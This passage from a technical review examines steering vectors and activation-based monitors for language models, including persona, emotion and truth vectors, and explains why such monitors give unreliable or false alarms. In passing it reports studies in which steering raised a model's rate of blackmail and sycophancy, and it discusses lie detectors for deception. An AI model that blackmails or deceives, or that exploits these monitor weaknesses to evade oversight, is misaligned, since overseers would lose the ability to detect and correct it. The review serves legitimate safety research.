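In *TOPOSTEER*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) found a balanced component while developing a way to choose layers for steering. They used about 700 pairs for each of six behaviours from Model-Written Evaluations. The two texts in a pair differ only in the final answer, "Yes" or "No". The activation difference includes "Yes" minus "No" if the behaviour's answer is "Yes", and the same component with the opposite sign if it is "No".

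They estimated this component in three steps:

1. Average the differences for pairs in which "Yes" shows the behaviour. This gives c + w.
2. Average the differences for pairs in which "No" shows it. This gives c − w.
3. Subtract the second average from the first and halve the result, which gives w.

For example, if the two averages are (1, 3) and (1, −3), then w is (0, 3) and the mean-difference vector is (1, 0). The method assumes that the behaviour itself makes the same average difference in both groups. If the behaviour were stronger in the "Yes" group, the estimate of w would include part of c.

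The differences formed two groups of 350, and each pair stayed in the same group at all 32 layers. The axis between the groups hardly separated positive texts from negative ones, because each side had equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers.

Nguyen and colleagues then removed the axis from the activations to see how this affected two ways of ranking layers. An earlier method, LayerNavigator, combines directional agreement with a measure of separation along the steering direction:

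D = B/(B + W),

where B measures the variation between the positive and negative groups and W the variation within them. If the axis has a cosine of ε with the steering direction, removing it reduces B by a fraction ε² and W by some other fraction, λ. D rises only if λ is larger than ε². For example, if B and W are equal, ε is 0.3 and λ is 0.5, D rises from 0.50 to 0.65. A score for how well a vector separates two groups can therefore change because of an axis that says nothing about which group a text belongs to.

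TopoSteer, the new method, measures the total length of the shortest network of lines connecting all the differences at a layer. Removing the axis can only shorten this network. For the alliance-building behaviour, the same five layers still scored highest afterward. The removal brought LayerNavigator's ranking closer to TopoSteer's on one behaviour and moved it further away on the others. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the removal as a diagnostic rather than a fix, and did not steer with the altered data.

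TopoSteer favors layers where the differences are most spread out, which seems to conflict with the finding that datasets with scattered differences are hard to steer. A version that uses only the directions of the differences chose better layers than LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons and tied in one. The version that also uses their lengths did better in seven and worse in seven. The evidence for preferring scattered layers is mixed, but scatter does not always indicate a bad vector.

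Two groups of differences can also mean that a behaviour has two directions. To check whether it does, Nguyen and colleagues suggest looking at which pairs fall into each group. The average may be sound if the groups match the "Yes" and "No" answers, but the researcher may need more than one vector if they match different kinds of question.

### Correct answers and preferred answers

A component can be balanced in one set of pairs and constant in another. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that vectors meant to represent correctness largely reflect which answer the model assigns a higher probability. They call the set of all continuations that lead to the same answer an *answer basin*, and the total probability of those continuations its *mass*. For multiple-choice questions, they estimated mass from the model's scores for the option letters,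 averaged over different orders of the options.

Researchers built two vectors for each dataset. One came from 80 questions on which the model gave the correct answer more probability than a wrong one, and the other from 80 questions on which it preferred the wrong answer. For both vectors, they subtracted the activation for the wrong answer from the activation for the correct one, so if the vectors represented correctness, they should have pointed the same way. In two-dimensional projections, they instead pointed in opposing directions. This happened in both Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, on questions about science, social bias and safety.

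If p is the difference between a preferred answer and a less preferred one, the two vectors approach c + p and c − p. With c and p at right angles, their cosine is

(‖c‖² − ‖p‖²)/(‖c‖² + ‖p‖²),

which is negative whenever p is longer than c. If p were three times as long, the cosine would be −0.8. Yet a researcher who used only questions that the model answers correctly would get c + p from every sample, and the split halves would agree.

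The full vectors may be less opposed than their projections. Yu and colleagues projected them using principal component analysis, which normally finds the directions in which data points differ most. It can therefore leave out a component that all the points share, which here would be c.

As separate evidence, they trained two classifiers to recognise correct answers, one on questions where the model preferred the correct answer and one on questions where it preferred a wrong answer. They tested both on new questions against a baseline that chose the answer whose words were most probable on average under the model. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the first classifier did better than this baseline and the second did worse.

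The effect was weaker when Qwen2.5-3B wrote out its reasoning on mathematical word problems, where the two classifiers chose a correct response for 79% and 71% of questions. The 71% is hard to explain if the second classifier had learned only to favour answers the model rated unlikely.

Yu and colleagues also trained a classifier only on pairs of wrong answers, teaching it to pick the one to which the model assigned higher probability. For Qwen2.5-7B, it chose the correct answer to 78% of four-option science questions, compared with 50% for the baseline. A classifier can therefore appear to detect correctness when it has learned only the model's preferences.

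Whether p is unwanted depends on the vector's purpose. A model may prefer an answer because it represents that answer as true, and p would then help detect statements that conflict with what the model represents as true. It would be a poor guide to mistakes, because confident mistakes would score as correct. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends training truth classifiers on both compliant and deceptive contexts where labelled examples exist, and making sure that no output symbol always goes with the same answer.

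The model's preference also affected steering. Yu and colleagues built a vector from questions on which Gemma 3 4B preferred the correct answer, then used it to steer the model on other questions. The vector pushed the model towards whichever answer it already preferred, whether correct or wrong. This may be one reason why a single vector has opposite effects on different inputs.

Differences were also longer and more consistent when the model had a stronger preference. So choosing questions on which the model has a clear preference would improve directional agreement, even if the vector represented preference instead of correctness.

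### Function vectors and input format

Function vectors are sums of the outputs of selected attention heads. They involve no subtraction, so nothing cancels the effect of the prompt's format. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) built function vectors for seven relations between words, such as opposites and plurals, using prompts in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice.

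In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors clustered by question format, with an average cosine of 0.90 within a format. Vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple choice. This pattern would appear if each vector were the sum of a format component and a relation component. For example, if the format component is three times as long as the relation component, and all the components are at right angles to each other, vectors for two relations in the same format have a cosine of 0.9, and vectors for the same relation in two formats have a cosine of 0.1.

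The format of the prompts used to build a vector also affected which words it made more likely. Opiełka and colleagues gave the model a prompt that mixed examples of opposites with examples of translation into French and ended with the word "salty". Without steering, the model was most likely to begin the French translation. A function vector for opposites built from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One built from French prompts mainly raised the probability of the beginnings of French words for "sweet". One built from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 percentage points.

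They then built vectors from a different set of attention heads, chosen because their outputs for the same relation were similar across formats. These vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points for the three formats. They generally had weaker effects than function vectors when the formats matched, but transferred better to new formats. In all four models tested, the two kinds of vector shared none of their five highest-ranked heads.

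Contrast pairs avoid much of this problem because both texts usually have the same format. When Scherbakov and colleagues presented the same stories to Qwen3-8B in five prompt formats, the resulting mean-difference vectors had average cosines of 0.92 to 0.97 with each other. Vectors from separate halves of the stories had cosines above 0.99, so the format had a small effect that sampling noise cannot explain.

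### Splitting the differences into several directions

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, propose a method called Steering Vector Dissection, which looks for several interpretable directions in a set of activation differences. In one test, the positive texts were questions and answers about biomedical research from PubMedQA, and the negative texts were general instructions and responses from a dataset called Alpaca. The method has five steps:

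1. Record the activation at every token of the responses.
2. Match each positive activation with the most similar negative one in the same batch, and subtract.
3. Train a small sparse autoencoder on the differences. This is a network that learns to rebuild each difference by adding together a few directions from a fixed set. Here the set had 16 directions, and an average of four contributed to each difference.
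4. Steer the model with each direction and have another language model describe how the responses changed.
5. Use language models to discard directions that are irrelevant, redundant or poorly described.

Several positive activations can be paired with the same negative one, so the average of the paired differences may not equal the plain mean-difference vector. The two are equal in ordinary pairing, where each text appears once.

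For one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the method produced four directions, which concerned cell signalling and gene regulation, medical treatment, research findings, and diseases and their complications. The plain mean-difference vector introduced a wider mix of ideas, including mouse models, immune signalling and the fuel consumption of heavy traffic.

To compare them, Hiramatsu and colleagues steered responses to 128 general instructions and had a language model describe the main concept that steering introduced into each response. They converted these descriptions to vectors and calculated their average cosine similarity, which is higher when steering introduces similar concepts across instructions. They repeated the test with two simpler sets of directions. One set contained randomly chosen individual activation differences, and the other came from singular value decomposition, a standard technique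 that finds the directions accounting for most of the differences' squared length. They filtered both sets in the same way. The numbers in brackets show how many directions remained.

| Model and layer | Plain mean | Dissection | Random differences | Singular value decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 13 | 0.185 | 0.331 (4) | 0.209 (3) | 0.396 (4) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 | 0.205 | 0.329 (4) | 0.187 (2) | 0.452 (3) |
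| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 0.176 | 0.455 (2) | 0.249 (1) | 0.554 (5) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 0.143 | 0.406 (4) | 0.389 (2) | 0.325 (1) |

Dissection gave more consistent effects than the plain mean in all four cases, but part of the improvement came from filtering, since random differences that passed the filter also beat the plain mean in three cases. Singular value decomposition scored higher than the autoencoder in three of the four cases, although some of its directions concerned topics far from medicine, such as climate change.

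These scores measure consistency, not validity. One of the Llama directions mainly made the model use the word "patients" often, which is a consistent effect but not much of a representation of medicine. Hiramatsu and colleagues repeated the procedure with a different random seed and found broadly similar concepts but different numbers of directions. They compared the descriptions from the two runs but did not report cosines between the directions, so it is unclear how repeatable the directions are.

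An autoencoder can separate two components only if their relative strength varies between differences. If every difference were c + u, the concept plus the unwanted component, a single direction would reconstruct them all perfectly, and nothing in the data would show that this direction combined two components. Separating them would require other pairs in which the concept appeared without the unwanted component.

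### Why repeatability tests need new templates

Suppose that each template for writing pairs adds its own unwanted component, equal in length to c and perpendicular to c and to the components from other templates. With enough pairs, two vectors from the same template have a cosine close to 1. Two vectors from different templates approach a cosine of only 0.5, because they share only c. Each vector's cosine with the concept approaches 0.71, the square root of 0.5. Comparing vectors from different templates can therefore reveal an error that is hidden when all the vectors come from one template.

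Using several templates also reduces the error. With m templates in equal proportions, the cosine with the concept approaches 1/√(1 + 1/m), which is 0.89 for four templates and 0.95 for ten. The unwanted components in effect act as noise, with the number of templates as the sample size.

This works only if the templates are designed independently. Suppose half of the squared length of each unwanted component is common to all the templates, perhaps because their designers all made the positive texts longer. Vectors from two templates would then have a cosine of 0.75 with each other, which implies a cosine of 0.87 with the concept, but the true cosine with the concept would still be 0.71. Even an unlimited number of such templates would only raise it to 0.82. Rewording an existing template is therefore a weaker test than having someone else design a new one.

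As with Noël's prompts, testing on new topics does not rule out an unwanted component that the pairs share. *Rift* (2026) trained classifiers on a small Qwen model's activations to detect lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested them on other subjects. The classifiers transferred almost perfectly. But every prompt for a lie used the same invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. *Rift* acknowledges that the classifiers may have learned this difference, and suggests a stricter test in which they are trained on one form of deception and tested on another.

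Scherbakov and colleagues came closer to an independent test. They used two language models to write the stories, and vectors built from one model's stories classified the other's with a median AUROC of at least 0.993. However, both models got the same one-sentence description of each pair of opposing concepts. The description for reward hacking, for example, contrasts an agent that works earnestly toward a goal with one that exploits the reward system for credit. If that sentence led both models to make the honest agent sound more hardworking, the vector would partly represent effort and could still classify both models' stories accurately.

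## Persona and emotion vectors as monitors

A persona vector is a mean-difference vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy or cruelty. It comes from responses in which the model itself acts out the trait, whereas Scherbakov and colleagues built their vectors from stories about other characters. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *Persona vectors*, and other researchers have since applied their method to many more traits.

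### How researchers build and read a persona vector

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe Chen and colleagues' method, which has four steps:

1. Write opposed system prompts, some telling the model to show the trait and others telling it to do the opposite.
2. Have the model answer a set of questions under each prompt.
3. Ask another model to rate how strongly each response shows the trait, from 0 to 100, and discard responses that did not follow the instruction.
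4. Average the activations over all the tokens of each remaining response, average these over the responses on each side, and subtract.

If a model told to be rude also writes shorter answers, the vector will include the difference in length.

The third step can also leave no responses to average. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applied the method to 53 traits in two models. One of the models, gpt-oss-20b, refused to answer when its system prompt contained the word "evil", so there were no positive responses. Zeng and colleagues instead used a vector from a fine-tuned version of the model. Safety training can therefore make it hardest to build vectors for some of the traits developers most want to monitor.

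Monitoring uses the projection described at the start. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) calculated this projection from the activation at the last token of a system prompt, before the model wrote anything. They did this for eight traits in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, using five pairs of system prompts and 40 questions per trait. The scores were meant to show people designing a chatbot how it would behave.

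### Scores for prompts at five levels

To test the scores, Karny and colleagues had another model write 25 system prompts per trait, five at each level from 1 (little of the trait) to 5 (a lot). They calculated R², the share of the variance in scores that the requested level explains. R² was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, about 0.56 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination.

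Real prompts may differ much less than this. The five levels have a variance of 2, but two neighbouring levels, such as 3 and 4, have a variance of only 0.25. If the noise stays the same, R² falls as follows:

| R² with levels 1 to 5 | R² with levels 3 and 4 only |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 0.73 | 0.25 |
| 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 0.34 | 0.06 |

A score that easily tells a cold chatbot from a warm one may say little about which of two fairly warm chatbots is warmer.

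Even the original figures are probably a little high, because Karny and colleagues chose the layer with the best average R² on these same prompts. They also found that shorter prompts got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, so the score partly measures length.

The test compared scores with the trait level requested in a prompt, which may differ from how the chatbot behaves. Karny and colleagues also had 80 people design a chatbot for emotional support and predict its traits. The predictions differed from the persona scores for 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. Karny and colleagues concluded that people misjudge how their chatbots will behave, but some of the mismatch could come from errors in the scores, especially for a trait like hallucination.

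### The effect of selecting extremes

Lu and colleagues, who introduced the Assistant Axis, also built vectors for 240 traits, including "dramatic", "calm" and "bitter", in three models. For each trait they used five pairs of opposed system prompts and generated 2,400 responses for each pole. A judge model rated every response from 0 to 100, and they kept a trait only if at least ten of its positive–negative pairs differed by 50 points or more. This left all 240 traits in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and 239 in Gemma 2 27B.

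Strong contrasts are a good way to find a direction, because a longer mean difference lowers the noise ratio. They are a poor way to find out how reliable the scores will be in use. Suppose that a trait's true scores in ordinary traffic follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, and that the errors also have a variance of 1. The researcher can test the same vector on three sets of texts:

| Texts | Variance of true scores | Reliability |
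|---|---|---|
| All ordinary traffic | 1 | 0.50 |
| Only the top and bottom tenths of ordinary traffic | 3.25 | 0.76 |
| Opposed prompts, with averages three standard deviations above and below the ordinary average | 10 | 0.91 |

The error is the same in every row, but testing on extremes raises reliability by increasing the variance of the true scores. The opposite happens in the Stroop task. A developer who saw only the last row would expect far too much of the monitor.

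Persona vector scores may also be less accurate on ordinary traffic, which varies in many ways besides character. On 18,777 responses from a collection of real chats, Lu and colleagues found that the main directions along which characters differ explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations. They think the rest mostly reflects content and syntax. Differences in content and syntax will add noise to a persona vector's scores if the vector is even slightly aligned with them.

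Some traits may vary little from one response to the next. Zeng and colleagues call a trait "natural" if a model scores at least 70 out of 100 on it without steering and steering adds no more than 10 points. By this definition, 24 of the 53 traits were natural in Qwen3-8B and 29 were in gpt-oss-20b, including all nine traits related to working as an agent, such as resourcefulness. A monitor would have trouble ranking ordinary responses on these traits, but it might still detect a sudden drop.

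### Predicting harmful answers

Lu and colleagues tested the Assistant Axis more directly as a monitor. They asked models to play one of 275 characters and answer a harmless question, which gave 2,750 openings. They measured how far each answer had moved from the default assistant, then followed each opening with each of 440 harmful requests. This distance correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the share of replies that were harmful, so it explained 15% to 27% of the variance in that share.

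An alarm on this axis would miss little of the harm in this test but raise many false alarms. Answers near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful ones, but answers far from it often led to harmless ones. For example, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Because the test deliberately covered a wide range of characters, the correlation could be weaker in ordinary conversations.

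It is also unclear how much information the score adds to the text of the conversation. In a separate set of simulated conversations, Lu and colleagues used a list of numbers representing the meaning of each user message to predict the score of the model's next response. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the score. Requests for checklists and technical help kept the score near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's inner life moved it away. An alarm could therefore go off because a user is upset, even if the model responds well. Using activations is justified only if the score predicts bad responses better than the user's message does.

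### Emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 171 emotions in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, describes how they did it:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote 12 short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics. The instructions banned the name of the emotion and its direct synonyms.
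2. They averaged the model's activations over each story, starting at the 50th token.
3. For each emotion, they subtracted the average for all the other emotions' stories from the average for its own.
4. They recorded activations for neutral dialogues, found the directions that together explained half of the variance, and removed these from every emotion vector.

Step 4 deals with variation that has nothing to do with emotion. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the neutral directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the cleaned vector is

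v′ = v − Σ (v · pⱼ)pⱼ.

Removing dimensions that depend on topic can make an emotion vector's scores much more reliable. Suppose the first number in an activation depends on the emotion, with a true variance of 4 and an error variance of 1, and the second depends only on the topic, with a variance of 100. An emotion vector pointing along (0.95, 0.30) is only about 17 degrees away from the first dimension, but topic accounts for most of the variance in its scores, so their reliability is 0.27. Removing the second dimension raises the reliability to 0.80.

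Step 4 can't remove an unwanted component that varies among emotional stories but hardly varies among neutral dialogues. For example, if stories about fear have shorter sentences than other stories, but sentence length is similar across the neutral dialogues, the fear vector will still partly measure sentence length. The step could also remove some real emotion from the vectors if the "neutral" dialogues differ in warmth.

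#### Evidence for using them as monitors

According to Barenholtz's summary, Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's activations predicted which emotion a character was feeling, and that the emotion representations influenced Claude's behaviour, including how often it resorted to blackmail or sycophancy. The second finding supports monitoring more strongly because it links the vectors to behaviour developers want to prevent. Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms*, a commentary from Stanford, concludes that a kind of psychiatric monitoring could be useful for language models.

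However, a vector's influence on behaviour doesn't show that a high score is a good warning. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) point out that Sofroniew and colleagues' vectors track the emotions of any character in a text, not only those of the model. A vector for desperation could give a high score because a novelist has asked for help with a desperate character.

Barenholtz also tested how much of the emotion evidence could come from vocabulary. The original stories were not public, so he used 709 stories about 12 emotions that a smaller model had written from the same instructions. He represented each story by the average of its word embeddings, which ignores word order and context, and built emotion vectors with the same subtraction and cleaning steps. On new topics, these vectors separated each emotion from the other eleven with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, so stories about the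 same emotion evidently share many words even when they don't name it.

Averaged word embeddings contain no model of anyone's state of mind, so an AUROC in this range is weak evidence that a score reflects one. Barenholtz used different stories from the originals and did not test the effects on behaviour, so his result does not undermine Sofroniew and colleagues' stronger evidence. It does suggest using averaged word embeddings as a baseline, because if they predict blackmail as well as an emotion vector does, there is little reason to look inside the model.

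### When scores for different concepts move together

An alarm for one trait should depend only on that trait, but scores for different concepts are often correlated. Martorell and Bianchi measured these correlations using vectors for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They built each vector from opposed system prompts, dividing the difference between the two groups in each dimension by the variance within the groups. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user.

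The vectors passed two basic checks. Steering with them changed the tone of responses in the intended direction. Also, responses written under an instruction such as "be as happy as possible" nearly always scored higher than those written under the opposite instruction, typically by 2 to 7 standard deviations.

The correlations between scores for different concepts ranged from −0.85 to 0.79. Most were weak, with a median absolute value of 0.15, but a few were very strong. Martorell and Bianchi measured the scores just after asking the model to rate its own state, and the correlations might differ at other points in a conversation.

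Comparing the vectors would not have revealed the strongest correlations, because the cosines between them only ranged from −0.45 to 0.54. The covariance between two scores is

d₁ᵀ Σ d₂,

where d₁ and d₂ are the two directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. If activations varied equally in every direction, the correlation between the scores would equal the cosine between the vectors. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so even vectors at right angles can give correlated scores.

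Suppose that an alarm for one trait goes off when its score is more than 2 standard deviations above average, which happens for 2.3% of texts if scores follow a bell curve. The table shows how often it would go off for texts whose score on a second concept is exactly 2 standard deviations above average:

| Correlation between the scores | Chance of an alarm for the first trait |
|---|---|
| 0.79 | 25% |
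| 0.15 | 4% |
| 0 | 2.3% |
| −0.85 | Almost zero |

With a correlation of 0.79, the alarm is about eleven times as likely as usual. It may be correct, because the two states may really occur together, as boredom and sadness often do in people, but it is a mistake if the first vector partly measures the second concept. A strong negative correlation could hide a problem, for example by keeping an anger score low whenever a model was both angry and cheerful. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs texts that contain one concept without the other.

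*PERSONA* (2026) gives an example of how a monitor could overstate one trait when another changes. Its vectors for nervousness and carelessness had a similarity of 0.60, but steering with the nervousness vector changed judged carelessness only 18% as much as it changed nervousness. If the 0.60 is a cosine, moving an activation one unit along the nervousness vector would raise its carelessness score by 0.60, so the carelessness monitor would react far more strongly than the behaviour did.

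Alarms are harder to interpret when many vectors are used at once. In Lu and colleagues' three models, between four and seven dimensions explained 70% of the variance among the trait vectors, so 240 alarms would provide far fewer than 240 independent pieces of evidence. If each had a false-alarm rate of 1%, a harmless text would set off 2.4 alarms on average. If the alarms were independent, about 91% of harmless texts would set off at least one. If they were correlated, fewer texts would set off any, but those that did would set off many at once, which could look like strong confirmation of a problem.

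### Stable directions, reliable scores and good alarms

Even a stable direction with reliable scores may not make a *good alarm*, one that goes off for most of the cases that matter and few of the others, at a threshold chosen in advance. The studies in this section provide evidence about different parts of this:

| Study | What it compared | What this bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Vectors from different stages of a model's training | Direction |
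| Karny and colleagues | Scores with the trait level a prompt requested | Score |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Activations with the emotions of characters in stories | Score |
| Barenholtz | Word-embedding scores with the emotions of characters in stories | What the score measures |
| Martorell and Bianchi | Scores with instructions, other scores and later turns | Score |
| Lu and colleagues | Scores with the rate of harmful replies afterwards | Score, and partly the alarm |

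Moskvoretskii and colleagues built persona vectors at 17 points during the training of OLMo-3 7B. The earliest usable vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of that training, yet they could still steer the finished model. The difference would matter more for monitoring. If activations varied equally in every direction, scores from an early and a late vector would have a correlation of only about 0.3. Some of the difference may be noise, since each vector came from at most 100 responses on each side of the contrast, and fewer passed the judge's filter early in training.

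#### Why a reliable score may not make a good alarm

Only the few texts with the highest scores set off an alarm, and small errors matter most for those texts. Suppose a developer builds two vectors for the same trait from separate prompts and flags the 1% of conversations with the highest scores on each. If the scores follow bell curves and have a reliability of 0.7, the second vector will flag only about 27% of the conversations that the first one flags. At a reliability of 0.9, the usual standard for important decisions, it will flag about 54% of them.

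Even an accurate alarm can give mostly false warnings when the behaviour it detects is rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a million conversations show a dangerous trait, and that an alarm catches 90% of these and flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 900 dangerous conversations and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 92% of its warnings will be false. If the scores for dangerous and harmless conversations follow bell curves with equal spread, this alarm has an AUROC of about 0.995, higher than many vectors that researchers describe as working very well.

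The right threshold may also depend on the kind of request. Martorell and Bianchi compared scores at the start of a model's next ordinary response with scores at the start of its answer to a rating question. The rating question typically moved the score by 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the previous response moved it just as far. A threshold chosen from ordinary turns could therefore fail when a user asks for a one-digit answer.

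#### What repeat measurements would add

Martorell and Bianchi's comparison of consecutive turns is the closest these studies come to a repeat measurement. The median correlation between scores was 0.50, which would be the reliability if the model's state stayed the same and the errors were independent. Real changes between turns would make this estimate too low, while errors shared because of the topic would make it too high. The scores also came from single tokens, and averages over whole responses might be more stable.

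A better test would use a random sample of ordinary conversations. Researchers could score each conversation with several vectors built by different people from new prompts and questions, then score reworded versions of it. Comparing the scores would show how much the ranking of conversations depends on who built the vector and how much it depends on wording. The same data would show which traits' scores rise and fall together in the traffic being monitored, and whether repeated measurements flag the same conversations.

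To find out how well the alarm works, people would also have to judge some of the conversations without seeing the scores. A small random sample would contain too few examples of a rare trait. If one conversation in 1,000 shows it, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three examples. Researchers could read a larger share of the high-scoring conversations and correct for this when estimating error rates, but they would still have to read some low-scoring ones to estimate how many cases the alarm had missed.

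## Vectors that detect a concept but fail to steer toward it

Judging conversations by hand is slow, so researchers may test a monitoring vector by steering with it instead. If adding a deception vector makes a model deceptive, the vector seems to represent deception. But a vector that fails to steer the model may still be a good monitor.

### Why detection and steering can differ

Detection depends on how activations differ between texts that show the concept and texts that lack it. Steering depends on how the model's later layers respond when someone changes an activation. Let v be the mean-difference vector and g the gradient of the behaviour, a vector giving the change in the behaviour per unit of change in each dimension. For small multipliers, adding λv changes the behaviour by about

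λ(v · g).

Suppose v is (2, 0). Adding v raises the behaviour by 2 if g is (1, 0), leaves it unchanged if g is (0, 1), and lowers it by 2 if g is (−1, 1). The monitoring scores are the same in all three cases because they don't depend on g.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that the components that drive a language model's output are partly separate from those that produce the concept score. Disabling components that contributed only to the output changed the next token in at least 92% of cases but left the concept score almost unchanged. The separation was weaker for truthfulness than for other concepts.

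### Vectors that steer backwards

Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, studied mean-difference vectors built from the outputs of single attention heads. They call a vector *inverted* if it meets three conditions:

1. It separates texts well, with positive texts scoring higher.
2. The concept becomes steadily weaker as the multiplier rises, measured by a rank correlation between the two.
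3. The effect is large. Its size is the highest average concept score reached with a negative multiplier minus the lowest reached with a positive one.

A vector is inverted if its average effect is the opposite of the one intended. Even a vector that works on average can have the opposite effect on some inputs, which are called anti-steerable.

To find inverted vectors, Torop and colleagues steered every head that separated the texts well, trying more than 40 multipliers and discarding those that damaged the output. They did this for corrigibility, wealth-seeking, myopia, refusal and truthfulness in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. From each of the 15 combinations of concept and model, they took the three inverted vectors and the three regular ones with the largest effects, then measured all 90 again on new questions. One inverted vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen had an AUROC of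 0.97, yet the model chose wealth-seeking answers less often as the multiplier rose.

Because they picked the strongest cases, the 45 inverted vectors don't show how common inversion is. A full count in Gemma is more informative. It covers vectors with an effect of at least 0.3 and a rank correlation of at least 0.8 in either direction:

| Source of the vector | Vectors tested | Strongly inverted | Strongly regular |
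|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 529 | 42 | 52 |
| Whole layers | 91 | 0 | 9 |

Inverted steering was nearly as common as normal steering among attention heads. Most of the concept vectors in earlier sections come from whole layers, where the largest inverted effect in Gemma was 0.25.

An inverted vector, which steers a model away from its concept, can still detect that concept accurately. Similarly, warming a thermostat's sensor turns the heating off and cools the room, even though the sensor measures temperature correctly. Some attention heads might be part of a similar feedback process, but Torop and colleagues did not establish why the inversion happens.

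#### Correcting the sign

Torop and colleagues also found a way to identify inverted vectors without generating any text:

1. Steer one head with several multipliers while the model reads a question.
2. In each later head that separates the texts well, measure how far the activation moves along that head's own concept vector. Divide this by the standard deviation of the head's scores across questions.
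3. Find the slope of this movement against the multiplier, and average the slopes over the later heads.

This average is called the *spoof score*. A negative score means that adding the vector makes later heads respond as if the concept were absent. The sign of the score correctly classified 82% of the 90 vectors.

Inference-Time Intervention, a standard steering method, selects the attention heads that best separate the texts and steers them all with the same sign. Reversing the sign for heads with negative spoof scores improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, which covered promoting and suppressing five concepts in three models. The improvements ranged from 0.9% to 138%, and all three exceptions were in Qwen.

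For refusal in Gemma, they also tried leaving out the inverted heads. A judge model rated refusal from 1 to 4, and the unsteered model scored 2.45:

| Method | Score when promoting refusal | Score when suppressing refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.48 | 2.46 |
| Inverted heads left out | 2.73 | 2.26 |
| Inverted heads reversed | 3.18 | 2.15 |

The original method barely steered the model here, although every head it used detected the concept well. A wrong sign caused the failure, so it would have been a mistake to reject the vectors because of it.

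### Mathematical concepts and emotions

Gangloff steered two models with vectors for mathematical concepts, measuring steering strength as a fraction of the typical length of an activation. In the larger model, steering worked as intended only at strengths between 0.15 and 0.55. Weaker steering had no clear effect, and stronger steering made the text incoherent.

Even within that range, the text changed little. Gangloff passed each steered text back through the unsteered model to get its monitoring score, and asked a judge model whether the text was more about the concept. On unrelated prompts, inserting one real sentence about the concept raised the score by 0.15 standard deviations, and the judge often detected the change. Steering raised the score more, by 0.21 standard deviations, but the judge almost never detected a difference. This is also a reason for caution about monitoring, since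 the score can rise without a visible increase in the concept.

To see why steering was so weak, Gangloff estimated a *writing vector* for each concept, the direction that most increases the model's tendency to write the concept's name. This is the direction of g when the behaviour is writing that name. Adding a concept vector moves an activation along the writing vector only in proportion to the cosine between them, so a cosine of 0.02 means the concept vector must be 50 times as strong to have the same effect. The results for the two models were:

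| | Mathematical concepts | Emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cosine with the writing vector | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.06 to 0.09 |
| Strength needed, relative to the writing vector | 50 to 100 times | 11 to 18 times |
| Median rank of the name among the tokens the vector promotes | 160 to 29,000 | 20 to 60 |

Unrelated directions in these models typically have cosines of about 0.015, so most mathematical concept vectors are nearly perpendicular to their writing vectors. The emotion vectors are better aligned with their writing vectors, though still not closely, and the difference is enough to matter. Gangloff notes that when Sofroniew and colleagues steered with an emotion vector at a strength of only 0.05, the blackmail rate in one scenario rose from 22% to 72%. The comparison is rough because the models and the measured effects differ.

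Gangloff suggests that emotional texts differ in tone, which affects almost any next word, while the next word in a mathematical text is often a connecting word such as "therefore", whatever concept the text is about. This remains a hypothesis. Emotion vectors can also have quite specific effects. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports that steering changed a model's judgment of the emotion in 47% of images, but its judgment of gender in only 2%.

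The mathematical vectors separated texts about a concept from other texts with an average AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79, whereas simple word statistics reached 0.98. This gap is a better reason to doubt the vectors as monitors than their weak steering.

### The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis

So far g has been the same for every input. If g varies, even a precisely estimated vector can work on some inputs and fail on others. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a geometric explanation for such differences.

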